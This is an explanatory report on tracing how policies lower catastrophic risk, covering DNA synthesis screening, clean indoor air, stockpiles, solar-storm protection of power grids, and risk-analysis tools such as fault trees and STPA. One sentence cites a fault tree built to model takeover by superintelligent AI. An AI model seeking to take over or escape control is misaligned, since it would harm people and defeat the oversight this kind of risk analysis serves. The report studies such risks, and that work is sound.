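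*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues in detail for acting at this link. Its authors and their research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points at which a government could intervene, and found none as promising. The paper argues that nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and that an order reveals both what the customer wants and who the customer is. Relatively few companies make long stretches of DNA, which makes them easier to regulate. The authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

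### Step 4: whom the rules bind

At the end of 2026, "mandatory screening" was still largely a proposal. The US had the most developed rules. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy, described in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological security. Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, run orders through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The requirements arrive in phases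 and take full effect in October 2027.

The policy replaces a 2024 framework that also applied only to recipients of federal money but let suppliers vouch for their own screening. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese news report on the change, Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

The new policy binds researchers with federal grants, but the attacker in the pathway probably has no grant. The policy would therefore affect the attacker's behaviour only if suppliers that want the grant-holders' business also screen everyone else. NTI points out that these suppliers may do so but are not required to, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told reporters he hopes the policy will push companies to screen all their customers.

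A little evidence suggests that this can happen, even abroad. IFP spoke to at least one German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US grants, though one supplier doesn't show how common the effect is. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to the US market may, without a treaty, spread screening to other countries.

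A law that binds suppliers directly could remove the need for this extra link. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to write regulations on the security of DNA synthesis. A Republican and a Democratic senator introduced it on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to a committee. In November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine it with a House bill and to cover every supplier, whoever its customers are.

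The British government had only published guidance. Ministers were considering legislation in August 2026, and one option was to add screening to existing law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The EU's Biotech Act, a largely deregulatory package, includes screening as a security provision. But IFP reported in June 2026 that no government had yet put a screening mandate into effect.

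### Step 5: from behaviour to a smaller hazard

Suppose that a general mandate is in force and that 100 people try to obtain dangerous DNA. The figures that follow are invented. Sixty of the attempts pass through firms that the mandate covers. Those firms flag 80% of the 60, which is 48. In 70% of the flagged cases, the firm refuses the order or the police step in, which stops about 34. The share of attempts that the mandate blocks is then

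> 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336, or about 34%

Fewer people get the material, so a deliberate pandemic becomes less likely. How much less likely depends on three numbers. Published evidence bears on the first, coverage, but it comes in several units.

*Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the US research consortium EBRC, describes the screened share of commercial DNA as unknown. It also reports a suggestion by the International Gene Synthesis Consortium that its members, who screen voluntarily, represent about 80% of global DNA synthesis. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that an outsider can identify. The 80% estimate and the newer count could both be roughly right if a few large firms make most of the DNA, or if many firms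 screen without advertising it.

The same problem affects estimates of what a national law would cover. A law that bound every American supplier would cover 25% of the roughly 200 firms that make gene-length DNA, by IFP's estimate, but 55% of the world market, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026).

The calculation needs the share of *attempts* that pass through covered firms, which neither of these figures measures. That share would match the share of sales only if people planning an attack chose suppliers as ordinary customers do, but they have an obvious reason to avoid covered firms.

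IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to correctly identify dangerous orders in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) repeated these goals in November in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Mandates in the US, China and the EU would not be enough to reach the first goal, because by IFP's figures only 69% of gene-length suppliers are there. Even with perfect compliance, about a third of firms elsewhere would also have to screen.

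### Step 6: assumptions and the counterfactual

Each link rests on an assumption that may be false. One is that suppliers will comply even though screening costs them money. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, while a competitor that skips it may win the business. The cost may be falling. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer. On a typical gene-length order of $70 to $210, the cost of a check would fall from 7–20% of the price to less than 2%.

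Another assumption is that someone will enforce the rule. NIST has to write the standards, verify the software and test suppliers, but the US policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy is not sure the money will arrive, and Esvelt expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

The penalties could also encourage concealment. Under the US policy, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives a university a strong reason to train its staff but also a reason to keep quiet about any breach it discovers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the general point that blame discourages people from creating risks but encourages them to hide the risks they have created.

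The chain from behaviour to risk also rests on the assumptions that attackers exist, that they need synthetic DNA, and that they must buy it rather than get it another way. IFP reports no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so nobody can estimate the number of attempts from past ones. The 34% figure describes what would happen to an attempt if somebody made one, not how often attempts would be made.

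Many firms already screen voluntarily, so some attempts would be blocked even without the mandate. Suppose that, in that case, 40 of the 100 attempts would have gone through those firms. The firms would have flagged 70% of them, or 28, and half of those, or 14, would have ended in a refusal or an arrest. The mandate then accounts for only 20 of the 34 blocked attempts. Comparing the mandate with no screening at all would credit it with all 34.

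Cost-benefit studies depend on these same links. A British analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, cited by IFP, found that society would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening in the UK, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. If the benefit is proportional to the reduction in risk, the policy would break even with about 29% of the assumed reduction. That is a comfortable margin, but it could disappear if attackers bought from other countries. The Straits Times notes that British rules will have limited effect unless other major centres of DNA synthesis adopt them too.

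### Step 7: substitution and timing

Someone whose attempt is blocked may succeed by another route. Suppose that half of the people the mandate blocks do. Then 17 of the 34 blocked attempts still succeed, and the share that the mandate prevents falls to 17%. If half of the people blocked by voluntary screening would also succeed by another route, voluntary screening alone would have prevented 7%, so the mandate adds about 10 percentage points.

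Substitution therefore matters as much as coverage. Raising coverage from 60% to 90% would increase the share of prevented attempts from 17% to 25%. Keeping coverage at 60% but reducing the share who find another route from a half to a quarter would have the same effect. Which option is cheaper depends on the case, but a government that considers only DNA suppliers will not compare them. IFP accepts that even 80% or 90% coverage would leave some risk, and it also calls for controls at other points.

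The 17% is also an average, and the mandate may stop less capable attackers more often than highly capable ones. Suppose that 10 of the 100 attempts come from highly capable groups, and that these 10 account for 90% of the chance that an attack kills a tenth of humanity. If all 17 prevented attempts are among the other 90, the mandate lowers the risk of that catastrophe by only about 2%. It would still prevent smaller attacks, which is valuable, but they are not the harm named in step 1.

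IFP worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande on a model that follows one attacker through repeated attempts. The attacker may give up before ordering, order from a supplier that doesn't screen, or get past one that does. An attacker who fails may give up, attract the police or try again. IFP found that patchy screening has almost no benefit, but that the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50–60%.

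In a simplified model, an attacker makes up to three independent attempts. At 60% coverage, each attempt has a 33.6% chance of being blocked, so the chance that all three fail is 0.336³, or about 4%. At 90% coverage, each attempt has a 50% chance of being blocked, and the chance that all three fail is about 13%. Increasing coverage by half therefore more than triples the chance of stopping the attacker. Arresting the attacker after the first attempt would reduce the risk far more than refusing the order, because it would also prevent the later attempts.

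Zakaria and colleagues, by contrast, want governments to treat the adoption of screening as a spectrum, with steps that poorer countries can afford. The two positions are compatible only if countries continue through the steps to high coverage. IFP's published results from Casagrande's model cover only mail-order, gene-length DNA, although its authors say the same model applies to other routes. Readers have to request a copy of the model, so they can't easily check how much the result depends on its inputs.

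Deterrence works in the opposite direction from substitution. IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. In cities that introduced it, car theft fell sharply although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. In the running example, if the mandate deterred 20 of the 100 people from trying anything, the number who succeed would fall from 93 to about 67, rather than 83. But the comparison with car theft probably overstates how well screening deters attackers. A professional thief steals many cars and will sooner or later take one with a transmitter, whereas an attacker might place very few orders.

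An otherwise sound policy can fail because it comes too late. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the history of American screening as a series of reactions. Scientists synthesised a virus in 2002, which showed that the technology could be misused, and private organisations developed voluntary screening software in the mid-2000s. Federal guidance from 2010 was still unchanged in 2022. The funding condition came in 2024, and its stricter replacement will not apply in full until October 2027, 25 years after the virus was synthesised.

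Even a fixed deadline may not help. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that companies would face a more demanding definition of dangerous DNA from 13 October, although the government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised. The November policy then replaced the whole framework. A supplier could reasonably have waited to see the final rules. A later administration can also revise the new policy, since it is an executive one.

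IFP describes screening as a stopgap until vaccines and protective equipment are widely available. If that is right, most of its value comes in the next several years, and a law passed after those defences are in place will prevent much less harm than the same law passed now.

### Step 8: signs that a link has failed

Before the policy starts, its advocates should say what would count against it. Otherwise they can treat almost any outcome as a success, especially when the usual outcome is that no pandemic happens. For the US policy, the observations might be these:

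| Link | What would show that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Grant-holders buy only from certified suppliers | Purchase records show that funded laboratories buy elsewhere |
| Suppliers screen private customers too | Certified suppliers fill private orders without checks |
| Screening flags dangerous orders | NIST's tests find that suppliers regularly miss them |
| Somebody acts on a flag | Suppliers ship flagged orders, or the authorities leave reports unread |
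| People whose orders fail give up | Investigations find that they obtained material elsewhere |
| Fewer successful attempts mean less risk | Intelligence shows that the most capable groups never needed to order DNA |

The first four links run from policy to behaviour, and an auditor could check them within a year or two. Evidence about the last two, which run from behaviour to risk, would be rare and often secret, so a government could have excellent data on compliance and still know little about the policy's effect on pandemics. Naming the observation that would test each link shows which links nobody is monitoring.

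### Cleaner indoor air

For a policy on indoor air, the same steps lead to a different part of the pathway. A government might require the owners of schools, offices and hospitals to meet a clean air standard. Owners would install better ventilation and filters, and each infected person would then pass an airborne disease to fewer of the people who share a room with them. The policy works on exposure because the hazard still exists but less of it reaches people.

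Filters in a classroom therefore work just as well whether a pandemic starts naturally, by accident or with an attacker who got DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen. A government that is unsure which of these will cause the next pandemic can count the filters' benefit in all three cases, whereas DNA screening helps mainly against a deliberate attack.

The size of the benefit depends on how easily the disease spreads. Suppose cleaner air prevents a quarter of all transmission. If each infected person would otherwise infect 1.2 others, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. If each would otherwise infect four, the number falls to three and the disease still spreads rapidly, although hospitals gain some time. Infections per case fall by a quarter in both outbreaks, so that figure alone doesn't show whether the policy would end the outbreak or only slow it.

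The policy may fail to change behaviour if an owner installs the equipment to pass an inspection and then switches it off to save electricity. Measuring the air in occupied rooms would reveal this, which a count of installed filters would miss. Even if behaviour changes, risk may not fall, because people also infect one another at home, where the rule doesn't apply, or because the disease spreads mainly by touch. As a side effect, cleaner air might persuade sick people that they can safely go to work.

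Old buildings slow progress. But the counterfactual is easier to study than for screening, because colds and influenza spread through the same rooms every winter. Researchers can therefore compare buildings with and without the equipment long before any catastrophe.

### Stocks of respirators and vaccines

Under a third policy, the government would buy respirators (tight-fitting masks that filter the air) and store vaccines against likely threats, mainly to make people less vulnerable when the disease arrives. A respirator could also count as reducing exposure, since it keeps the pathogen out of the wearer's lungs. But the main reason to stock respirators for nurses, power-plant operators and lorry drivers is that a society becomes far more fragile when these people fall ill or stay at home.

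This pathway matters for a threshold of 10% because a disease that kills a small share of those it infects could still cause many more deaths if water, electricity or food deliveries stopped. A stock of respirators helps keep these services running only if the right workers receive them in the first days, the masks fit, and people wear them for whole shifts. An exercise in which a water company tried to equip its staff within 48 hours would be a better test of the theory than counting boxes in a warehouse.

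Without a stockpile of respirators, a government would try to buy them during the emergency, at the same time as everyone else. The benefit of the stockpile is therefore having respirators in the first week instead of months later. The delay can be longer for vaccines. IFP notes that the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in global history, but that low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

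Hospitals that know about a national stock may run down their own, which is a mild form of substitution. Cooke describes this as moral hazard, the tendency of people with some protection to take more risks. If hospitals kept half a box less for every box in the national warehouse, the country would gain only half of what it paid for.

Commenting on the US screening policy, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said screening was necessary but only one of many measures, and she wanted more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen resilience to biological threats. To trace that policy's effect, an analyst would still need to know which products the laboratory will deliver, who will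 use them and how soon after an outbreak begins.

Stored vaccines are less independent of screening than they seem. A government stocks vaccines against the diseases it expects, but an attacker capable of beating the screening may release something else. The stock could then be much more likely to work in an average outbreak than in one caused by such an attacker. Respirators and clean air don't depend on guessing the pathogen in advance, as long as it spreads through the air.

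## Which diagrams and models help with the tracing?

A list is enough to trace a short pathway like the one for DNA screening. A list becomes hard to follow when an accident has several causes, or when a later step affects an earlier one, so analysts usually draw a diagram instead. They have many kinds to choose from. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) surveys more than 100 risk-assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selects ten that AI developers could borrow.

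Five tools cover most of what someone needs to trace a policy's effects: theory-of-change diagrams, bow-ties, fault trees paired with event trees, causal loop maps, and system-theoretic process analysis. Applying all five to one case, a solar storm that causes a long blackout, makes them easier to compare.

### A solar storm and a stock of spare transformers

The Sun sometimes throws clouds of magnetised plasma towards the Earth. They disturb the planet's magnetic field, which drives electric currents through long conductors on the ground, including power lines. According to the news site Silicon Canals, these currents behave more like direct current than the alternating current that grid transformers are designed for. The transformers, which raise and lower voltage, can overheat. Quebec is unusually exposed because its long high-voltage lines cross rock that conducts electricity poorly.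 In March 1989, a solar storm blacked out the province for about nine hours.

The larger fear is that a solar storm could destroy many transformers at once. Manufacturers build the biggest ones to order, so a region without spares might wait months for power. *Solar storm risk to the north American electric grid* (Lloyd's, 2013) calls an extreme storm almost inevitable in the long run, although unlikely at any given time. The damage it would do is less certain. *Protecting the Electric Grid from Geomagnetic Disturbances* (GAO, the US Congress's audit office, 2018) describes solar storms as a risk to the American grid, but one of unclear severity.

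Suppose a government proposes to buy a stock of spare transformers. The stock would make the grid less vulnerable, because engineers could replace damaged transformers sooner. It wouldn't change the hazard, which is the storm, or the exposure, which is the long lines.

### Theory-of-change diagrams

People who evaluate social programmes draw a theory of change as a row of boxes joined by arrows. The first box holds what the programme does and the last holds the result its designers want. They label each arrow with the assumption it depends on. The evaluation scholar Carol Weiss made an influential case for this approach in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), an essay on evaluating community programmes for children and families.

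For the spare transformers, the row might read:

> The government pays for spares → manufacturers deliver them → utilities store them near vulnerable substations → crews install them within weeks of a storm → power returns before water and food supplies fail

The policy is the first box. Someone who had only read the budget could easily miss the assumptions that the spares fit the substations, that roads and bridges can bear the spares' weight, and that the crews have fuel.

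Weiss later distinguished *implementation theory*, which covers how a programme is delivered, from *programme theory*, which covers how the delivery produces the result. The blog post *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* illustrates the difference with a programme that staff carry out correctly and that gets good results, but not for the reasons its designers expected. The same could happen with the spares. After a storm, power might return within days and a minister might credit the stock, even though operators had switched off the transformers in time and crews had not needed to install any spares.

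A theory-of-change diagram doesn't rule out such rival explanations, and some researchers doubt the approach can deal with them, as Weitzman and Silver report in *Facing the Challenge of Evaluating a Complex, Multi-Site Initiative*. Its record in practice is mixed. In *Theory based evaluation in practice*, Birckmayer and Weiss (2000) examined six published evaluations and found that it was not always clear how the data related to the theory. But at least one evaluation identified unnecessary parts of a programme. Ten years after Weiss's 1997 chapter on the subject, Rogers described programme theory in *Theory-Based Evaluation* as commonplace but often used simplistically.

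A theory of change diagram starts with the policy, so it also leaves out how often storms happen and what else could cause a long blackout. It can therefore be correct at every step even when the danger is negligible.

### Bow-ties

A bow-tie diagram, named for its shape, starts from an accident instead of a policy. The analyst writes the unwanted event in the middle of the page, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls, meant to stop the event, go between the causes and the event. Reactive controls, meant to limit the damage, go between the event and the consequences.

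Here the event in the middle could be "many transformers in one region burn out". A solar storm is one cause, and sabotage might be another. The preventive controls against the storm include series capacitors, which block the damaging currents on a line, and a plan for operators to reduce the load when forecasters warn of a storm. The reactive controls include spare transformers, emergency generators and stored water.

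A policy appears on a bow-tie diagram as a new control or as a way to keep an existing control working. More detailed diagrams also include *escalation factors*, which are conditions that weaken a control. For example, if a hospital's generator has fuel for only three days, the analyst can note that limit beside the generator on the diagram and add a delivery contract to supply more fuel.

The spares count as a reactive control only because of the event the analyst put in the middle of the diagram. If that event were "a region loses power for months", the same spares would be a preventive control. Two agencies could therefore disagree about whether a country neglects prevention simply because they chose different events.

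The drawing makes gaps easy to see, but it doesn't show how much harm each control would prevent. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory looked in the grid of western North America for lines longer than 150 miles without series capacitors, assuming that the currents mainly enter long lines. They then simulated transformers failing at both ends of those lines. They concluded that the region was not substantially at risk, because it had relatively few such lines. If their assumption is right, a subsidy for more capacitors there would fill a visible gap on the bow-tie but prevent very little harm.

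Koessler and Schuett recommend bow-ties because they are simple and quick, but warn that they leave out interactions between causes, consequences and controls. For example, the blackout that makes the hospital need its generator may also stop the pumps at the fuel depot. A detailed bow-tie could also help a saboteur, for instance by showing which substations have no spare.

### Fault trees and event trees

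A fault tree and an event tree together roughly cover the two sides of a bow-tie diagram, but they also show how failures combine and let the analyst calculate probabilities.

The analyst draws a *fault tree* backwards from the accident. Where several things must all happen, an AND gate joins them. Where any one is enough, an OR gate does. A months-long blackout caused by a storm requires a severe storm AND a failure of protection AND the lack of a spare. Protection might fail because no usable warning reaches the operators OR because the equipment doesn't work. If these happen independently in 12% and 9% of severe storms, then protection fails in

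> 1 − (0.88 × 0.91) = 0.199, or about 20% of severe storms

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe a fault tree they built for a takeover by superintelligent AI. They think much of its value comes from laying out the assumptions and seeing how each relates to the risk, since the numbers are often very uncertain.

An *event tree* starts with the first event, here the storm, and branches forward at each point where things can go either way. Suppose that a severe storm has a 1% chance of happening each year, that protection fails 20% of the time, and that no spare is at hand 50% of the time. The chance of a long blackout is then

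> 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1% a year

The policy changes a number at one branch. If the stock cuts the chance that no spare is at hand to 10%, the result is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02% a year. All the branches together look like this:

| What happens in a given year | Without the stock | With the stock |
|---|---|---|
| No severe storm | 99% | 99% |
| Severe storm, protection works | 0.8% | 0.8% |
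| Protection fails, spares at hand | 0.1% | 0.18% |
| Protection fails, no spare, long blackout | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The policy lowers the chance of at least one long blackout in a century from about 9.5% to 2%. The chance of a severe solar storm in that time stays at about 63%, because the policy doesn't affect the Sun.

The tree can also be used to compare policies. Better protection that failed 10% of the time instead of 20% would lower the yearly risk to 0.05%, a smaller reduction than the stock achieves. But Baum and Barrett propose dividing the fall in the probability of catastrophe by the cost. If the stock cost $400 million, each $100 million would remove 0.02 percentage points of risk. If the better protection cost $200 million, each $100 million would remove 0.025 points, so a government should buy the protection first. The stock would then remove only 0.01 points per $100 million,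 because the spares would be needed after fewer storms. A government may therefore have to work out the effects of combining policies before it can tell which to buy first.

All these results are proportional to the chance of a severe storm, so if that chance were 0.1% a year instead of 1%, every benefit would be a tenth as large. DHS (2011), a paper from the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that without a sense of how likely severe storms were, cost-benefit analyses had been unable to show that strengthening the grid was worthwhile.

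Event trees also reduce things that vary by degree to yes-or-no branches. According to the science writer Aaron Sidder, a 2026 study of storms and the American grid predicts that a 100-year storm, which has a 1% chance of happening each year, would cut off power to 3.5 million people and 91,000 businesses. A 250-year storm would affect up to 5 million people and more than 135,000 businesses. An event tree with one branch for "severe storm" would not distinguish between the two.

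This simplification can make the stock look more effective than it is. Suppose the stock runs short 70% of the time after the most destructive quarter of the storms that get past the protection, and 10% of the time after the rest. The average is then 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 25%, and the yearly risk is 0.05% instead of 0.02%. *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* also assumes a uniform spare capacity of 33% worldwide, but a real stock might be held in a few rich countries.

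Koessler and Schuett think fault and event trees may be too simple on their own for catastrophic risks from AI, which involve politics and economics as well as technical failures. The trees suit a power grid better, since engineers can test its parts. But the tree above stops at a long blackout, and 5 million Americans without power would not be a global catastrophe. To show that the stock lowers the risk of a global catastrophe, an analyst would have to explain how a blackout could spread or grow until it killed a large share of humanity, which is hard to draw as a series of branches.

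### Causal loop maps

A *causal loop map* is designed for damage that feeds on itself. The analyst writes down quantities that can rise or fall and joins them with arrows. A plus sign means that the second quantity moves in the same direction as the first, and a minus sign means that it moves in the opposite direction. For a long blackout, one loop might be:

> length of blackout → (−) fuel supply → (+) speed of repairs → (−) length of blackout

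A longer blackout leaves less fuel, less fuel slows the repairs, and slower repairs prolong the blackout. A loop with an even number of minus signs, like this one, makes a change bigger, while one with an odd number works against the change. For example, a longer blackout might persuade neighbouring countries to send more crews, who would speed up the repairs.

A policy can appear on the map as a new quantity or as a change to an arrow. The stock of transformers would speed up repairs, but the repair crews would still depend on fuel. Reserving fuel for the crews would weaken the first arrow. The event tree stops at whether a spare transformer is available, so it gives no reason to buy the fuel.

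Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021), in *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, built a map of this kind to show how climate change might lead through food shortages to the collapse of societies. They reviewed about 3,000 publications from a database of academic papers and kept 41 that used data on the period since 1990. They drew a map for each, with about 950 quantities and 1,150 links in total, then grouped these into 39 quantities and 105 links. Where findings about a link conflicted, they used the version with the most support.

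No modern society has collapsed the way ancient ones did, so the map uses deaths from starvation, deaths in conflict, and emigration as substitutes for collapse. It shows climate change reducing harvests, which makes food scarcer and more expensive. Hunger contributes to starvation, migration and conflict, and conflict makes the hunger worse.

The map has no separate list of places to intervene, but several of its quantities are things that governments can change:

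- *Incentives to cut emissions* would reduce the warming itself, and so the hazard.
- *Food subsidies* would keep food affordable after a bad harvest, which makes people less vulnerable.
- *International food trade* would bring in supplies from elsewhere, though Richards and colleagues note that it also leaves a country open to sudden trade restrictions.
- *Services such as education* would affect how well people use the food they have.

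The thickness of each line represents the amount of evidence for that link and its colour the type of evidence, so readers can see where there is little research. But a thick line doesn't mean a strong effect. Of the 41 studies, 20 concern deaths in conflict and only nine concern starvation, probably in part because researchers have good datasets on conflict. None of the 41 studies connects starvation, conflict deaths or emigration to collapse itself, so the last step of the pathway is supported only by argument.

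The map contains about 32,000 feedback loops, far more than anyone could check by eye, and it can't show which of them matter most. Richards and colleagues also acknowledge that such maps don't show delays or thresholds, so a subsidy that takes effect a year after a famine looks the same as one that arrives in time. Researchers need a simulation to estimate how large effects are and how quickly they occur, and the team hoped its map would help improve existing simulations. Two members of the team and another researcher later produced a simulation study, *International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality* (2023), which builds on the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*.

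### System-theoretic process analysis

Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) to identify how such accidents could occur. As Koessler and Schuett describe it, the method treats safety as a matter of control. People and machines have to keep a system out of dangerous states, and the analyst looks for ways they might fail to do so.

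For the grid, the work has four stages:

1. **Define the losses and the dangerous states that could lead to them.** The loss is a months-long blackout, and the dangerous state is that transformers carry currents that overheat them. Leveson calls such a state a "hazard", whereas in disaster studies the hazard would be the storm.
2. **Draw who controls what.** Forecasters warn grid operators, operators change the flow of power, sensors report the currents back to them, and a regulator sets the rules for everyone.
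3. **Ask how each action could be unsafe.** An operator might fail to disconnect an overheating transformer, or disconnect it too late. They might disconnect it when its neighbours are already near their limits, causing the very blackout they wanted to prevent. Or they might reconnect it during a lull, just before the storm returns.
4. **Look for the reasons.** The substation may have no sensor, or the operator may fear being blamed for cutting off a city for nothing.

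A fault tree of equipment failures would probably omit the fear of blame, because no equipment is broken. Legal protection for operators who disconnect customers after an official warning could reduce that fear, and it is unlike any of the other policies. In an STPA diagram, a policy can appear as a new rule, a new controller or better information for an existing controller.

American utilities had until 30 June 2026 to send their 2025 measurements of storm currents to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. On the drawing, this requirement is an arrow from the grid back to the people who oversee it. Slides by Olson (2026) show what such reporting can reveal, listing five equipment events during the Gannon storm of May 2024, including one in which operators deliberately reduced a generator's output. In November 2025, a monitor in the Midwest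 again recorded one of the region's highest currents, but nobody reported equipment outages caused by solar storms that year. That might mean that protection had improved, or only that the currents were weaker elsewhere.

The inventors of STPA claim it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques. Others think it may find different causes rather than more, which would still make it useful alongside those techniques. STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, and there is no standard way to do it. It also gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether sensors would reduce the risk more than spares. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to start with a bow-tie and use STPA for the complicated parts.

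### A check for missing pathways

An analyst can use all five tools well and still overlook a pathway. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) offers a way to search for such gaps. It describes a catastrophe by three features: the critical system that breaks down, the mechanism that spreads the breakdown around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. In the paper's example, an asteroid becomes a global catastrophe because nobody can deflect it, its dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight ruins the food supply.

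Avin and colleagues sort critical systems into seven groups, including physical systems, human cells, ecosystems and technology. They identify three kinds of spread mechanism: global natural processes, networks that people have built, and things that copy themselves, such as viruses. They also distinguish four levels at which failures can occur, from individuals to relations between institutions. That gives 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 combinations, most of which an analyst could probably dismiss quickly.

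For the blackout, the critical system is the electricity supply, the storm has a worldwide reach, and the failure is that no institution paid for spares. The analyst can now change one feature at a time, for instance by replacing the storm with a computer worm that copies itself and might shut down grids in many countries without damaging any transformers. The spares would then be useless, although the government might have presented them as protection against long blackouts in general.

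The same exercise can reveal extra benefits. For example, food that grows with little sunlight would help after several kinds of catastrophe. Avin and colleagues caution that a policy relevant to several dangers does not automatically deserve priority, since probability, effectiveness and cost also matter. They also don't claim that their scheme would identify every unexpected danger.

### Choosing a tool

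For new and complex problems, Koessler and Schuett recommend combining several techniques. The best one to start with depends on what the analyst most needs to find out:

| Question | Tool | What to check separately |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen between the policy and its result? | Theory-of-change diagram | Whether something else could explain the result |
| Which defences exist before and after the accident? | Bow-tie | How much each defence is worth, and whether one event could disable several |
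| Which combinations of failures cause the accident? | Fault tree | Whether the failures are independent |
| How much would the policy change the probability of each outcome? | Event tree | Whether the probabilities change with the size of the event |
| Could the damage feed on itself? | Causal loop map | How large and how fast each effect is |
| Could an accident happen although every part works as designed? | STPA | How likely each unsafe action is |
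| Has the analyst overlooked a pathway? | The classification by Avin and colleagues | Whether the new pathway is likely enough to matter |

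## Where do proposals lose their causal path?

Someone who tries to draw one of these diagrams for a real proposal often can't finish it. The proposal's supporters may never have explained how it would lower a risk, or their explanation may include a link that doesn't hold. Even if every link holds, the policy may also create a new danger that cancels some of the benefit. The table sorts eleven failures into these three groups and gives a question that would expose each one.

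| Group | Failure | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| No stated path | Supporters offer the aim as the means | What will anyone have to do that they don't do now? |
| | Nobody names a scenario | What happens, step by step, in the catastrophe this would prevent? |
| | Supporters count an output as lower risk | Who will act differently once this exists, and how? |
| Broken path | The policy binds the wrong people | Must the people who could cause the catastrophe obey it? |
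| | It starts too late | How far will the danger have spread by the day it takes effect? |
| | It forbids what nobody was going to do | Who would have done this otherwise? |
| | It works only for ordinary disasters | Would it still work if everyone needed it at once? |
| Offset path | Protection draws people into danger | Who will move into the danger zone because they feel safe? |
| | An easy fix displaces harder ones | Which other measure becomes less likely? |
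| | The cure brings its own danger | What happens if the cure fails or suddenly stops? |
| | The response does the harm | Would supporters still want this if their opponents ran it? |

### Proposals with no stated path

In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, the United States, Germany, Japan and other countries renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The pact did not limit armies, provide for inspections or set a penalty for breaking it. The promise not to wage war was its only means of preventing war, and no government had to do anything differently after signing. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

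Defenders of symbolic laws reply that such laws can prepare the way for binding ones. The pact gives them some support, since prosecutors at Nuremberg relied on it to argue that Germany's leaders had committed a crime by starting the war. The ozone treaties are a clearer case. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to little more than research and cooperation, but two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits on chemicals that destroy ozone. Governments had already agreed to keep negotiating such a protocol when they adopted the convention. A supporter who expects a symbolic law to do the same should be able to name the binding rule that will follow and the people working on it.

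Other proposals describe a real change but never mention a catastrophe it would prevent. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published policy options for governments that want to understand global catastrophic risks. The document describes public administrations as slow to notice new problems, short of technical expertise and prone to failures of imagination. It suggests that some political systems may need structural reform so that policymakers consider future generations. That may well be true, but an official who considers future generations still has to choose between telescopes, vaccines and a hotline to a rival's military. Without a scenario, nobody can tell whether the reform would change that choice. One worked example would help a lot, such as a past warning that officials ignored but would have acted on under the reformed system.

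The most common way to lose the causal path is probably to treat outputs such as awareness, committees, reports and classifications as reductions in risk.

The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), an Oxford research centre, recommended building international attention and support for existential risk reduction. It argued that because these risks cross borders and generations, governments need shared political will to deal with them. But attention doesn't determine what governments will do. For example, a government that learns how dangerous a new weapon is may ban it or try to build it before others do.

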